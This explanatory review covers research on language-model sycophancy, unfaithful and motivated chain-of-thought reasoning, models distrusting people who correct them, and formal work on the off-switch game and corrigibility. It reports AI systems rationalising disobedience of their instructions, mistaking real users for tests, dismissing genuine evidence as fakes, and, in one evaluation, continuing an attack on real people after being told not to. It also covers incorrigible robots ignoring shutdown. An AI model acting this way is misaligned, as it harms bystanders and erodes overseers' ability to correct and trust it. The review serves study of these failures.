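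Newer models also seem less likely to give in to pressure, though they are not always more stubborn. In the tests in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5 was mostly low on both sycophancy and stubbornness, although with little reasoning it kept the same wrong answer to one physics question in 47.5% of cases. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that in late 2025 researchers could use arguments to get every model they tested to abandon basic factual, mathematical or logical claims. Some later models resisted appeals to their relationship with the user, which had worked before, and abandoned the claims only after further arguments.

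### The same error from outside

If models readily accept criticism from others, they might also catch more of their own errors when those errors seem to come from someone else. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning. They kept the problems where the model continued without correcting the claim, then asked the model to check its work and identify any mistake.

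In some trials they also repeated the claim word for word, labeled as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the model's stored memory. They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic problems, in 12 combinations of model and problem type, most with 30 problems. In 10 of the 12, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. These increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the models already rejected the claim at least two-thirds of the time without a new label.

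Repeating a claim draws attention to it, so the researchers needed to separate that effect from the effect of the label. The table shows arithmetic results for one model, Qwen2.5-72B.

| What the model received | Explicitly rejected the false claim |
|---|---|
| A request to check its reasoning | 16.7% |
| A warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors | 3.3% |
| The request, plus the claim repeated in plain brackets | 33.3% |
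| The request, plus the claim repeated inside meaningless tags | 40.0% |
| The request, plus the claim repeated as a user's message | 43.3% |
| The request, plus the claim repeated as stored memory | 70.0% |

Repetition helped, but labelling the claim as memory added another 30 points compared with meaningless tags. In a separate check, repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning had little effect.

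The models had often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. When Chen and colleagues looked only at final answers, the new labels made no significant difference. They conclude that models mainly struggle to flag the error, because training gives them plenty of practice in responding to other people's statements but little in rejecting a line of their own reasoning. A silent correction is enough for a user who wants only the answer, but it leaves the false claim in the record, where another system might rely on it.

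Silent correction did not always happen, however. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B arithmetic problems that it could solve and again inserted a false claim. The model adopted the claim in its final answer 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. So an error in a model's reasoning can mislead the model as well as go unmentioned. The researchers planted these errors, and the model may find its natural errors harder to notice, whether they are presented as its own or as someone else's.

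Models don't flag every outside error either. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, with requests from supposed students and professors for reading or search terms about false statements. Only 65.3% of the replies contained any pushback, and many of those mixed it with praise or agreement. The resistance that Chen and colleagues found was also easy to weaken. When they told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the stored memory as true and not check it, it adopted the false claim 70% of the time, up from 3.3%.

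## Do language models argue for conclusions they have already reached?

A language model may have largely settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Its chain of thought may then be a case for that answer, even though it comes first and looks like the way the model got there. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Unfaithful reasoning makes errors harder to correct, because refuting the argument may not affect whatever produced the conclusion.

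### How people explain their own choices

People do something similar. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, they gave other reasons for their choice, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without intending to deceive.

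In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly swapped the faces. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as detailed and confident as those for real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

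The participants had little reason to care which stockings or face they had picked, though they may have wanted to seem like people who choose for good reasons. People can evidently defend a conclusion they have little stake in.

### Answers that form before the reasoning

Researchers can't easily check when a person reached a conclusion, but they can examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple program trained to detect one particular fact from these numbers, such as which answer the model is about to give.

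*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Probes predicted each model's final answer from its activations just before it began reasoning. Most probes scored above 0.9 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, but on logic problems they scored 0.69 to 0.88. Most of the models also did much better on those problems when they wrote out their reasoning, so they were probably still working out the answer as they wrote.

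Cox and colleagues tested whether these early signals affected the answer by shifting the model's activations toward the opposite answer while it wrote. This often changed the answer, and more often than an equally large shift in an unrelated direction. In one case the model supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. However, the researchers continued the shift while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

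*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, found a similar pattern in three families of models. The activations at the end of each answer option already contained a judgment of whether that option was correct. When the researchers altered this judgment, the models made up reasoning to support the newly favoured option. Such reasoning was less common in step-by-step mathematics, where a model often can't determine the answer until it has done the calculation.

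A model that settles on an answer early can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most a fifth of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers. But when the reasoning was replaced with a misleading argument, all five models changed more than half of their correct answers on a task about spotting anachronisms.

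### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In those experiments, the model's early answer came from the question itself. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option, to see whether the models' reasoning would mention the hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag in the prompt marking an option as correct, or an answer the model had supposedly already given.

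Mirtaheri and Belkin called a model's reasoning motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present. Models seldom switched to an option that the hint did not favour, so the hints did more than unsettle uncertain answers. Of the hints, a supposed earlier answer had the strongest influence. Models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them much more often on common-sense questions.

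The researchers then excluded the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. In the rest, probes could predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether the hint would change its answer. Their scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, which is well above guessing but far from reliable.

When a model gives the hinted answer, it is hard to tell whether it would have given that answer without the hint. On this narrower question, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a separate model that had read the finished reasoning. Probes on the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

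Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes to track the hint through the reasoning. In one test of Qwen-3-8B with an expert's hint, a probe could identify the hinted option 99% of the time at the start, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. This suggests that the model returned to the hint as it approached its answer. It doesn't prove that the hint decided the answer, because probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it. Removing the hint changed the answer, which is better evidence of the hint's influence.

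### Rationalisation on ordinary questions

Models can also rationalise without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, where the correct answer was "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash said "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In one example, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it still said "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

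Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model was much more accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general lean toward "yes" or "no" on similar questions. The table gives some of the rates.

| Model | Pairs with unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before post-training | 3.25% |
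| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The Llama model without post-training had a higher rate of rationalisation than a related post-trained model. Rewards are therefore not its only source, and some of it may come from imitating human text.

These results might also arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, and the model then reasons honestly from those facts to a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because models sometimes kept their facts constant for one version of a question and altered them for the other. Probes also detected part of the lean toward "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began.

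More thinking didn't always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning, it was slightly more likely to argue for a conclusion it had already reached. It made up reasons to answer some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though the tests used only one kind of hint. The problem persists in small models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations by altering ordinary prompts and checking whether the response changed, and found many more unfaithful chains of thought in Qwen3-8B. In one, the model wrongly attributed its choice of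 the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's fame.

### How rewards can strengthen a rationalisation

Suppose a developer trains a shopping assistant with a grader that scores expensive recommendations higher. In some attempts the model reasons that the customer is short of money, recommends the cheap kettle and gets a low score. In others it reasons that quality pays for itself, recommends the expensive kettle and gets a high score. Training then makes everything in the high-scoring attempts more likely, including the argument about quality.

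If the developer later tells the assistant to save customers money, the model will already have a habit of recommending expensive kettles and an argument that seems to reconcile this with the new instruction. This can happen even if the model has no goal of making customers spend more. The reward reinforces whatever text came before the recommendation, even if that text didn't influence it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the reasoning influences the answer. They cut a model's reasoning short at each point and checked how likely the model then was to give its original answer. If *p*ₖ is that probability after *k* of the *T* tokens of reasoning, and *p* is the probability after all of them, then:

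causal importance = (1/*T*) · Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The result is close to zero if the model would have given the same answer without its reasoning.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of problems and rewarded it for correct answers. The causal importance of its reasoning to its answers fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On the problems where the reasoning ended up mattering least, the model still wrote it out, but training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

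Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested what happens when a rewarded habit conflicts with a later instruction. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, separately on five behaviours: complying with harmful requests (such as for instructions on robbing a bank), and recommending a risky option, a safe option, an immediate benefit or a delayed benefit.

For each training question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each containing some reasoning and an answer. Another copy of Llama scored responses to harmful requests by how fully they complied. For the other behaviours, an attempt scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Training then favoured the best attempt over the worst. After ten rounds, the models usually earned close to the maximum reward.

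Howe and Carroll then gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of the behaviour they had rewarded. In one question, a zen retreat had two paths. The first led to a garden that might contain hidden treasures or nothing, and the second led to a bamboo grove certain to contain several "mindfulness tools".

One model was trained to play safe, but its constitution required it to seek the highest potential payoff and accept risks. It chose the safer option, the grove, and wrote that the payoff principle supported this choice because the highest potential reward was "the certainty of finding unique mindfulness tools". Another model, trained to take risks but given a constitution that required caution, chose the riskier garden and called the risk manageable.

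A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the constitution, the question and the reasoning, and rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Over the ten rounds of training, the average rating for all five behaviours rose from mostly genuine to highly motivated, and the models followed their constitutions less and less.

The rating is only a rough measure of motivated reasoning. Its instructions listed ignoring the constitution as a sign of motivated reasoning, so it partly measured disobedience. The main prompt for four of the behaviours also asked the model what it wanted to do, then told it to explain how that choice fulfilled the principles, which is close to requesting a rationalisation. With a stricter prompt that went straight to the task, models obeyed more often, but in most settings they still obeyed less as training continued.

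The rationalisations occasionally fooled Gemini, the model checking them. In one case, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose a fine sword now over a legendary one in a year. It argued that it might not need a sword by then, and Gemini accepted the choice as correct. In such cases, Gemini recognised the answer as wrong when it saw it without the reasoning.

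Howe and Carroll trained a model entirely on examples that contradict its later instructions. Developers would be unlikely to do this, and Howe and Carroll leave open whether a model would rationalise if, say, 5% of its training examples were of this kind.

### Explaining a choice the model did not make

Developers use people's judgments of AI responses to train models, and Wu adapted the choice blindness experiment to these judgments. Fifty people compared pairs of responses and then justified their choices. When Wu secretly swapped the chosen response for the other one, they failed to notice 91% of the time.

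Wu then had fifteen language models choose between responses and give reasons, and calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. Unlike the people, the models could still see their earlier choice and reasons in the context.

When the models had stated their choice without giving reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false claim about what they had chosen. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its actual choice was still in the context. But a model that accepts and justifies a user's claim may be deferring to the user, which would be closer to sycophancy than to choice blindness.

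In experiments first published in 2025, the AI company Anthropic made a model treat a planted word as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then replaced its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally, the model said it was an accident.

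The researchers then added activations representing "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence, as if it had already been thinking of bread. This made the model report more often that it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Adding an unrelated concept did not have this effect, nor did adding "bread" only after the word had appeared. The model therefore seems to have checked something about its earlier internal state. Its report was accurate in a sense, even though its explanation was invented.

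Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect that something had changed when a concept was planted, but could not reliably identify the concept. The models often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple".

A model can report the real reason for a choice if it has a record of that reason. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers let chance determine a model's choice and then asked the model to explain it. The model gave an explanation that supported whichever choice chance had produced. When the researchers had already put a choice and a reason for it in the context, the model gave that reason.

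### Is this motivated reasoning?

Broadly, reasoning is "motivated" when something other than the evidence steers it. This label fits Howe and Carroll's models well, because past rewards for caution are not evidence that the cautious path has the higher payoff. It fits some of Mirtaheri and Belkin's cases less well, because an expert's opinion is evidence and following it may be sensible. In those cases, the model is at fault for presenting other arguments as its reasons, when they would not have led it to the same answer without the hint.

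These experiments give good evidence that a model's conclusion can be largely fixed before it writes an argument, at least in small models. They don't show that the model wants its conclusion to be true, as people do in Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll's risk-taking model did write that it wanted to take the first path, but the prompt had asked what it wanted to do.

One sign that a model had a stake in its conclusion would be if it gave up some reward to avoid information that threatened that conclusion, much as people in the experiment were willing to pay not to learn how they ranked. Howe and Carroll did not test for this. The nearest evidence may be Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model held on to an answer more firmly when the answer appeared to be its own, but a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier text could also explain that.

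Reaching a conclusion before reasoning can be useful. Cox and colleagues point out that a model with limited time gains little by re-deriving what it already knows, and may do better to trust a confident first answer than a faulty chain of reasoning. But when the first answer is wrong, the same habit leads the model to invent premises to support it.

If rewards cause some of these rationalisations, different training might reduce them. Yu and colleagues increased the effect of a model's reasoning on its answers by first training the model on a small set of good examples. Adding a reward for this effect, called causal importance, also worked and didn't reduce accuracy. But reasoning can influence an answer and still be a rationalisation. If a model persuades itself to disobey its constitution, its reasoning could score highly on causal importance.

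## Do AI systems distrust those who could correct them?

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released its language model Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early copy and told it what year it was. The model, whose training data ended in 2024, rejected what he said. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes Karpathy as writing on X that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

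Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles, images and search results. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that Gemini accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in images that were genuine. Karpathy then noticed that the model's Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini confirmed that the headlines were real and immediately accepted that it was 2025. It apologised and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong".

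Until then, the model had reinterpreted the evidence and distrusted the person who supplied it, and it could not get any other evidence. Other models have also blamed the user. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) found that altered models sometimes explained a mismatch with the user's request by deciding that the user was confused or had changed their mind.

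### Was the distrust unreasonable?

Before Gemini had a search tool, everything it saw came through Karpathy. People play tricks on chatbots, and anyone with an image generator can fake a picture. A trickster would have produced the same kind of documents as an honest user, so each extra article was weak evidence. In the same way, someone who suspects a critic of hostility soon stops giving weight to the critic's repeated objections. The model revised its belief as soon as it could use the search tool, a source that Karpathy didn't seem to control. If the belief had been fully self-sealing, the model would have dismissed the search results as fakes too.

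But the model should never have been so confident that it was 2024. Developers usually release a model months after its training data end, and people may use it for a year or more after that. Even before it is told the date, a model whose data end in 2024 should therefore assign more probability to 2025 or later than to 2024, so what Karpathy told it was likely to be true.

Gemini also claimed to see signs of forgery in genuine pictures, when a careful doubter would have admitted being unsure. It seems to have used its belief about the date to judge the pictures, and then used that judgment to defend the belief. Someone with a trapped fear of dogs makes the same mistake when they see a dog as threatening because they expect it to be, and then count what they saw as further evidence that dogs are dangerous.

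This is one anecdote about a pre-release copy, and Karpathy suspected that its built-in instructions were out of date. But similar doubts appeared after the release, sometimes even when the search tool was working.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

Google shows users a summary of Gemini's chain of thought, and some users have published what they saw. A newsletter writer asked Gemini 3 to edit an article about recent AI news. Its reasoning treated the article as fiction set in an imaginary November 2025, but its suggestions didn't mention this. In February 2026 another user asked who led the US Department of War. Gemini answered correctly, although its reasoning had suggested that the news reports might be satire or from an alternate reality. When the same user asked about the most surprising events of the year, Gemini considered whether it was in a testing mode.

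These doubts mostly wasted time, but they could also lead to errors. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a user asking Gemini to convert a website in Google's coding tool. Gemini offered to add references, but every link it supplied was dead. It then explained that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several current links.

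A model's belief that everything is a test can be very hard to dislodge, because a good test looks real. Realistic news and a user who insists that the situation is genuine could appear in either a test or real use. Even developers' assurances may do little to change the belief. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that instructions saying the users were real did not convince models, and that the style of the prompts could override those instructions. The models' doubt is partly reasonable, since researchers sometimes give the same assurance in tests.

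Some false alarms are easy to understand because the real conversations resemble tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) notes informally that when a detector mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

Anthropic's model Mythos 5 made a far more serious mistake in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing its hacking abilities. The model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, and stated that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person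 outside the test.

With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm.

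Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the target was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the project's owner was an AI. A human who used such an assistant might well have the same file, so the file was poor evidence for either conclusion. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the person was simulated.

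This one-sidedness supports Järviniemi and colleagues' suggestion that the model engaged in motivated reasoning. But a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### The off-switch game

A system might resist correction even if its only goal were to do what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this possibility with a simple model of a human and a robot, where "robot" can mean any AI system. The robot has a plan but isn't sure how much the human would value it. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

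Let *U* be the plan's value to the human, with switching off worth zero. Suppose the human knows *U* and always makes the right choice. If the robot acts immediately, it gets the average value of *U*, including the cases where the plan is harmful. If it waits, the human lets the good plans go ahead and stops the bad ones. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

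E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could either help or harm.

The robot needs no separate rule against disabling its off switch, because the human's decision whether to use the switch is evidence of whether the robot's plan is good. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but it would not be evidence about the plan, because lightning is as likely to interrupt a good plan as a bad one.

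### How much error will the robot tolerate?

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that if a self-driving car were taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. A simplified version of the game shows how reliable the human must be.

Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and −1 otherwise. The human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. If the robot acts alone, its expected value is:

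*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

If it defers, a good plan goes ahead unless the human wrongly stops it, and a bad plan goes ahead only if the human wrongly allows it. The expected value is then:

*p* × (1 − *e*) − (1 − *p*) × *e* = *p* − *e*

Deferring is better when *p* − *e* is greater than 2*p* − 1, which means *e* must be less than 1 − *p*. Since 1 − *p* is the probability that the plan is bad, the robot defers only if it calculates that the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

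| Robot's confidence in its plan (*p*) | Human's error rate (*e*) | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Defers |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Acts alone |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Acts alone |

The human is equally reliable in the first and last rows, but the robot stops deferring when its confidence rises to 0.95. If only 80% of such plans are good, the robot expects 0.90 from acting alone but gets 0.60, less than the 0.70 it would have got by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be difficult to correct. They also warn against too little confidence, because a system that can't tell which plans are promising won't be much use.

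They reach a similar result when the plan can have any value and the human is more likely to err when less is at stake. If the robot's estimate of that value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is:

σ² × E[*s*] − |μ| × P(human overrules the robot)

Here *s* measures how sharply the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as the plan's value rises. The first term increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices track the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human isn't perfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

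In these models, the robot starts with a description of how the human makes mistakes. A real system would have to estimate the human's error rate, and its existing beliefs could distort the estimate. Suppose 20% of a robot's plans are bad and the human errs 10% of the time. The human will wrongly object to 8% of plans and correctly object to 18%. If the robot attributes every objection to human error, it will think the human is wrong at least 26% of the time. That is above the 20% limit for a robot with *p* = 0.80, so it will stop deferring, even though most of the objections were correct.

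### The cost of obeying a mistaken human

A robot that always obeys will carry out its owner's mistakes. In the second row of the table, deferring would reduce the payoff by an average of 0.10 per plan. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this loss over repeated decisions. A human who sometimes made mistakes gave orders to a robot, which either obeyed every order or used the orders to work out what the human wanted and then chose the best action.

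Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that makes these inferences perfectly never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. To do better, it must sometimes disobey, and as it learns more, it comes to follow only the orders that are the best choice. A more error-prone human gives the robot more room to improve on obedience in the long run, but also slows its learning.

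The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the human. In simulations, Milli and colleagues omitted some things the human cared about from this model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For instance, a car whose model includes only speed and cost might treat a request for a quiet road as a mistake. When the model instead included extra things the human didn't care about, the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

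An otherwise ideal robot can also behave differently if it has a wrong estimate of how often the human makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues found that maximum likelihood, a simpler method of inference, avoids this problem in their model because it leads to the same actions whatever level of human error the robot assumes.

They also suggested a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks whether it can make sense of each order considered by itself. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should continue to obey. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of making them obedient.

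### When the robot has the wrong goal

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general approach behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve a human whose preferences it has to learn. People most need an off switch when they have made a mistake in building the system, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that such a mistake can remove the robot's reason to let people switch it off.

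In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. But in 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's goal, so it values the risky option at either 2 or 54.

Both of those numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risk whatever the human recommends. It also ignores an instruction to shut down, because shutting down has a payoff of 0. The risky option is disastrous in half of these cases, or 5% of the total. These disasters lower the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the robot could gain even if every other case went perfectly.

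The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend. But what the human actually wants isn't among the possibilities it considers, so the human's instructions can't teach it that. Carey argues that a wrong prior about the human's preferences can cause the same problem.

Carey also describes problems with several remedies. Programming the robot to obey every shutdown command works in the simple example, but another robot might find a way to avoid any situation where the switch is available. Offering a large reward for shutting down could make even a working robot shut down for no good reason. The ten-round check can fail if a robot can't distinguish a good action from a similar bad one, because it may seem to predict the human's choices perfectly and then always pick the bad one.

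A robot could, in principle, take into account the chance that its own goal contains a programming error. Carey replies that this would make the robot safe only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can program a system to reason about every possible world and set of values. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot would also need to have no reason to remove or avoid the module.

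Even perfect obedience protects people only if they give the right instructions. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a chatbot that tries to keep its user talking. It might ignore a request to stop, but it might also manipulate the user into never making one. Carey and Everitt prove that the user will not be worse off on average if the system meets three conditions:

- It shuts down when the user asks.
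- It ensures that the user asks whenever letting it continue would be worse than shutting it down.
- It can always shut down without making the user worse off on average.

The last condition prevents the system from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to turn it off. The second condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the user has to notice when something is wrong.

### Resisting manipulation without resisting correction

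Developers have good reasons to make models suspicious. Some users try to talk a model into doing harm, and attackers hide instructions in web pages and documents that a model might read. A developer may therefore train a model to distrust surprising claims and unusual requests. But genuine corrections can be surprising too, and a model that has learned to recognise manipulation can dismiss as manipulation any correction it finds implausible. Some users guess that such training contributed to Gemini 3's suspicions, while others guess that the cause was too much practice on tests.

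Making models more agreeable would replace this problem with sycophancy, and would let anyone talk them into a wrong answer. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to teach models when to change their answers. They had two small models debate trivia questions and recorded several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored well if it was correct or led to correct answers later. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using examples of resisting bad arguments, examples of accepting good ones, or a balanced mixture of both.

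The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, an older model. In one test, another model argued for false claims. In a second, the researchers responded to Llama's trivia answers by asking "Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopted false claims | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting good arguments | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
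| Resisting bad arguments | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Models trained only to resist rarely changed their answers when challenged, but they also resisted good arguments. Their accuracy varied greatly between training runs, so the 43.9% in the table is a rough figure. On a test that mixed helpful and misleading arguments, balanced training gave the best overall results. Across three models, it raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 63.9%.

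The models with balanced training mainly compared how plausible the two answers were, and gave less weight to how confident the other speaker sounded. This is a sensible way to choose between trivia answers, but it offers little protection against an error the model already holds firmly, because the correct answer can seem implausible to the model, as the true date did to Gemini 3.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could tell good persuasion from bad because their trivia questions came with an answer key. If the key had been wrong, the same training would have rewarded models for rejecting the truth. Many disputes about facts or values have no agreed answer key, so someone must first decide which arguments a model should learn to resist.

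## What happens when a system is trained on its own judgments?

Writing answer keys and grading attempts by hand is slow and expensive, so developers sometimes have a model do part of the work and then train the same model on the results. The model may write the tasks, supply the answer key or grade the attempts, and after training the process repeats with new tasks. The model thus influences both what it learns from and how that material is judged, much as the leaders of an echo chamber influence what their followers hear and how they judge it.

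### A loop that writes its own answer key

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, planted a trackable error in a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by training it on examples in which "at most *n*" meant "less than *n*", so that "at most 9" excluded 9. On questions where the two readings gave different answers, the model then followed the misreading about 92% of the time, or 75% in a version with weaker planting.

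The researchers then put the model through several rounds of self-play, in which a model learns from tasks it has written. Each round had five steps:

1. The model wrote tasks, each with a one-sentence description, a program to carry it out and a specific input.
2. A computer ran a program on that input, and the output became the answer key.
3. The model attempted each task eight times, seeing the description and the input but not the program.
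4. The loop kept a task only if between one and seven of the attempts matched the key.
5. Training made the matching attempts more likely, and the trained model began the next round.

The filter in step 4 removes tasks with no matching attempts because they give the model nothing to imitate, and tasks with eight because the model has little left to learn from them.

If the model misunderstands a task when it writes the program that works out the answers, the answer key will contain the same misunderstanding, because the computer only follows the program. Developers often still call a loop like this "grounded", because the answers come from running code.

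A task must pass three checks before it can directly correct the misreading. Suppose the task description is "Count the prices that are at most the limit", the prices are 4, 9, 7, 12 and 9, and the limit is 9. The right answer is 4, and the misreading gives 2.

- **The task must touch the belief.** This one does, because 9 is in the list. With a limit of 10, both readings would give 4, and the task couldn't expose the error.
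- **The key must contradict the belief.** The model's own program counts only the prices below 9, so its key is 2, and training rewards the misreading. A program written by someone who understands "at most" gives a key of 4.
- **The model must sometimes produce the right answer.** If all eight attempts give 2, none matches the key of 4, and the loop discards the task.

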